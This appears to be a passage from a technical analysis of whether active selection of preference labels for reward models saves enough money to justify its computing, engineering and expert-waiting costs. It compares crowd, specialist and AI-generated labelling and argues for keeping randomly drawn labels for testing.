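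| Project | Labels saved | Value of saved labels | After computing costs | After computing and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 30% | $3,900 | $3,200 | −$800 |
| Crowd | 5% | $650 | −$50 | −$4,050 |
| Crowd | 0% | $0 | −$700 | −$4,700 |
| Specialist | 30% | $9,750 | $9,400 | $5,400 |
| Specialist | 5% | $1,625 | $1,275 | −$2,725 |
| Specialist | 0% | $0 | −$350 | −$4,350 |

If computing is the only cost, the crowd project breaks even at a saving of 5.4% and the specialist project at 1.1%. Including the engineer's week raises these thresholds to 36% and 13%. A developer who already has working code, or who will reuse it on many projects, can use the lower thresholds. Otherwise, a 5% saving on the specialist project covers the engineer's cost only if the project needs about 1,600 labels or more.

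A last-layer score might need one GPU-hour a round instead of the five needed for adapter gradients. In the specialist project this would save $280, about the price of four reviews. If adapter gradients saved even 1% more labels than last-layer features, they would cover their extra computing cost. The choice between the two therefore depends on how many labels each saves and how long people have to wait for the scores. But no experiment has measured whether adapter gradients save more labels, or how many more.

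A selection rule can also increase the number of labels needed, since the one tested by Oh and colleagues often did worse than random choice. If a rule needed 10% more labels than the cheap alternative, the specialist project would pay $3,250 for the extra labels on top of the other costs. The 30% row is also optimistic for a project of this size. The one reported saving of about that much came from choosing among tens of thousands of existing labels, and nobody has shown that it holds for 500.

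### AI labels as the cheap alternative

For crowd work, the cheapest alternative may be to buy no human training labels. Banerjee and colleagues used language models to generate and label comparisons, at $0.0102 each for a helpfulness task and $0.0194 for summarisation. At every matched budget up to $1,000, models trained on AI-labelled data were at least as good as those trained on human-labelled data. Trained on $13,000 of human labels, two of three language models beat the best AI-labelled result on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. The results were judged by a language model, which agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, though on only 50 comparisons per task.

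The TikTok study supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 labelled the pool of about 26,000 comments for $28, and classifiers trained on its labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels costing $316. None of the four active rules, which included BADGE, reliably beat random choice. The active runs used at most 530 human labels, worth $44, so even a rule that cut this by 30% would have saved at most about $13, which pays for less than two hours on an H200.

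Specialist labels are harder to replace with an automated grader, but the gap between the grader and the experts may be smaller than expected. In *GDPval*, an experimental automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A developer can measure both rates on a few dozen comparisons in the relevant field before paying for hundreds.

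### The twentyfold overhead

Oh and colleagues report that active selection took 20.2 times as long as random choice per cycle, and conclude that the extra computation would be hard to justify even if it brought marginal gains. The figure covers generating the candidates, scoring and selecting them, and updating the language model. Their method computes no gradients for selection, so a gradient score would add backward passes, but a developer with a fixed pool of outputs wouldn't have to generate new ones. The ratio could therefore be higher or lower for scores that estimate an output's effect on a reward model.

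The extra computation costs little in dollars. Selection added 172 seconds per cycle on an H200. A run of 10,000 comparisons, in batches of 64 with four updates per batch, has 156 cycles, or 625 if every update counts as a cycle. Selection therefore adds 7 to 30 GPU-hours, which cost about $50 to $210, or at most 1.6% of the price of 10,000 crowd labels. But if AI labels cost a cent each, the whole set costs about $100, and selection would have to save at least half of the labels to pay for itself. The bigger problem in this experiment was that selection didn't save any labels.

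### Small batches and waiting experts

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, smaller batches helped D-optimal selection but had no clear effect on the other selection rules. A developer who uses uncertainty sampling therefore has little reason to use small batches and retrain often.

Whether anyone has to wait depends on how retraining time compares with labelling time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week from fewer than 20 annotators. At that rate, a batch of 125 takes about two hours and a batch of 1,000 about two working days. Shen and colleagues could retrain their small reward model in a few minutes, a short wait even after the smaller batch.

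In the specialist project, five experts each reviewing for five hours a day would together finish one batch of 50 per day. A five-hour update can run overnight, so nobody has to wait for it. If the updates ran during the day and the experts were paid to wait, the waiting would cost about $29,000 over the nine updates between batches, nearly as much as all the labels.

Even short waits become expensive when batches are small. With batches of ten, each expert reviews two comparisons and then waits for the next batch. If each of the 49 updates takes ten minutes, the waiting costs about $5,300, which is three times the value of a 5% saving and more than half the value of a 30% saving.

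The developer can avoid much of this waiting by choosing the next batch while the experts are still working on the current one. Fisher information scores work well for this because the developer can add the unfinished comparisons to H immediately and avoid choosing near copies of them. The probabilities will be one batch out of date, so the developer loses some of the benefit of small batches.

### Using the labels for the next model

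Developers replace their models often and may need to reuse expert labels for several of them. Labels chosen to fill the gaps in one model may be less useful for the next, which has different gaps.

Suppose selection lets the specialist project buy 350 labels instead of 500, and the first reward model is just as good. If those 350 labels are no more useful for the next model than 350 random ones, the developer will need another 150 to match the original plan. The extra labels cost $9,750, which is all the money saved on the first model.

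The evidence that actively selected labels lose value when a new model uses them is indirect. Lin and colleagues found that the best of three datasets for one version of Gemma-2B was the worst for another, but they made the datasets by grouping similar examples, not by running a selection rule for each model. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure how large that loss is.

A developer can check part of this without consulting the experts by recomputing H with the new model's features for the old comparisons. If the determinant of H is no larger than that of a random set of comparisons of the same size, the old selection no longer has an advantage in coverage. The outputs also become outdated, because they came from an earlier language model, which may make different mistakes from the current one.

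### Random labels for testing

Selected labels can't double as a fair test set. Suppose 90% of the pool is ordinary pairs, which the reward model ranks correctly 95% of the time, and 10% is hard pairs, which it ranks correctly 60% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 91.5%. If half of the selected pairs are hard, its accuracy on a test set selected the same way is 77.5%. Two selection rules would also produce different test sets, so the developer couldn't compare the rules' results.

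If the rule selects comparisons at random with known probabilities, weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability can correct this. Weighting can't correct it if the rule always takes the top-ranked comparisons, because the rest never enter the sample.

The developer therefore has to get some labels from a random draw and keep them out of training until the test is over. The TikTok researchers set aside 1,200 of their 5,000 human-labelled comments for evaluation and kept them out of the selection pool. Several people labelled each of these comments, so evaluation used more than half of the human judgements (about 4,350 of 8,150).

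This gives random choice an advantage that is easy to overlook when applying the break-even rule. A developer who labels 500 random comparisons can train on four-fifths of them, test on the rest, and rotate until every label has been used for both. With active selection, the developer needs separate test labels. If the specialist project uses 100 random labels for testing and selection saves 30% of the other 400, it needs 380 labels in total instead of 350. The overall saving is then 24%, even if the final model trains on the test labels after testing. The net gain falls from $5,400 to $3,450.

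A hundred labels also give only a rough estimate of the reward model's accuracy. If it matches 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval extends about eight points either way. Disagreement among experts limits how high the measured accuracy can be. Experts in GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each had the same independent chance of picking the better work, that chance would be about 82%, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 82% of single-expert labels.

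The test is too imprecise to show whether selection was worthwhile. By the same square-root rule, saving 30% of the labels is equivalent to lowering the error rate from 20% to 16.7% with the same number of labels. That 3.3-point difference is well within the test's margin of error. The developer can draw the random comparisons before selection starts and have the experts label them while the model retrains, which uses some of the waiting time.
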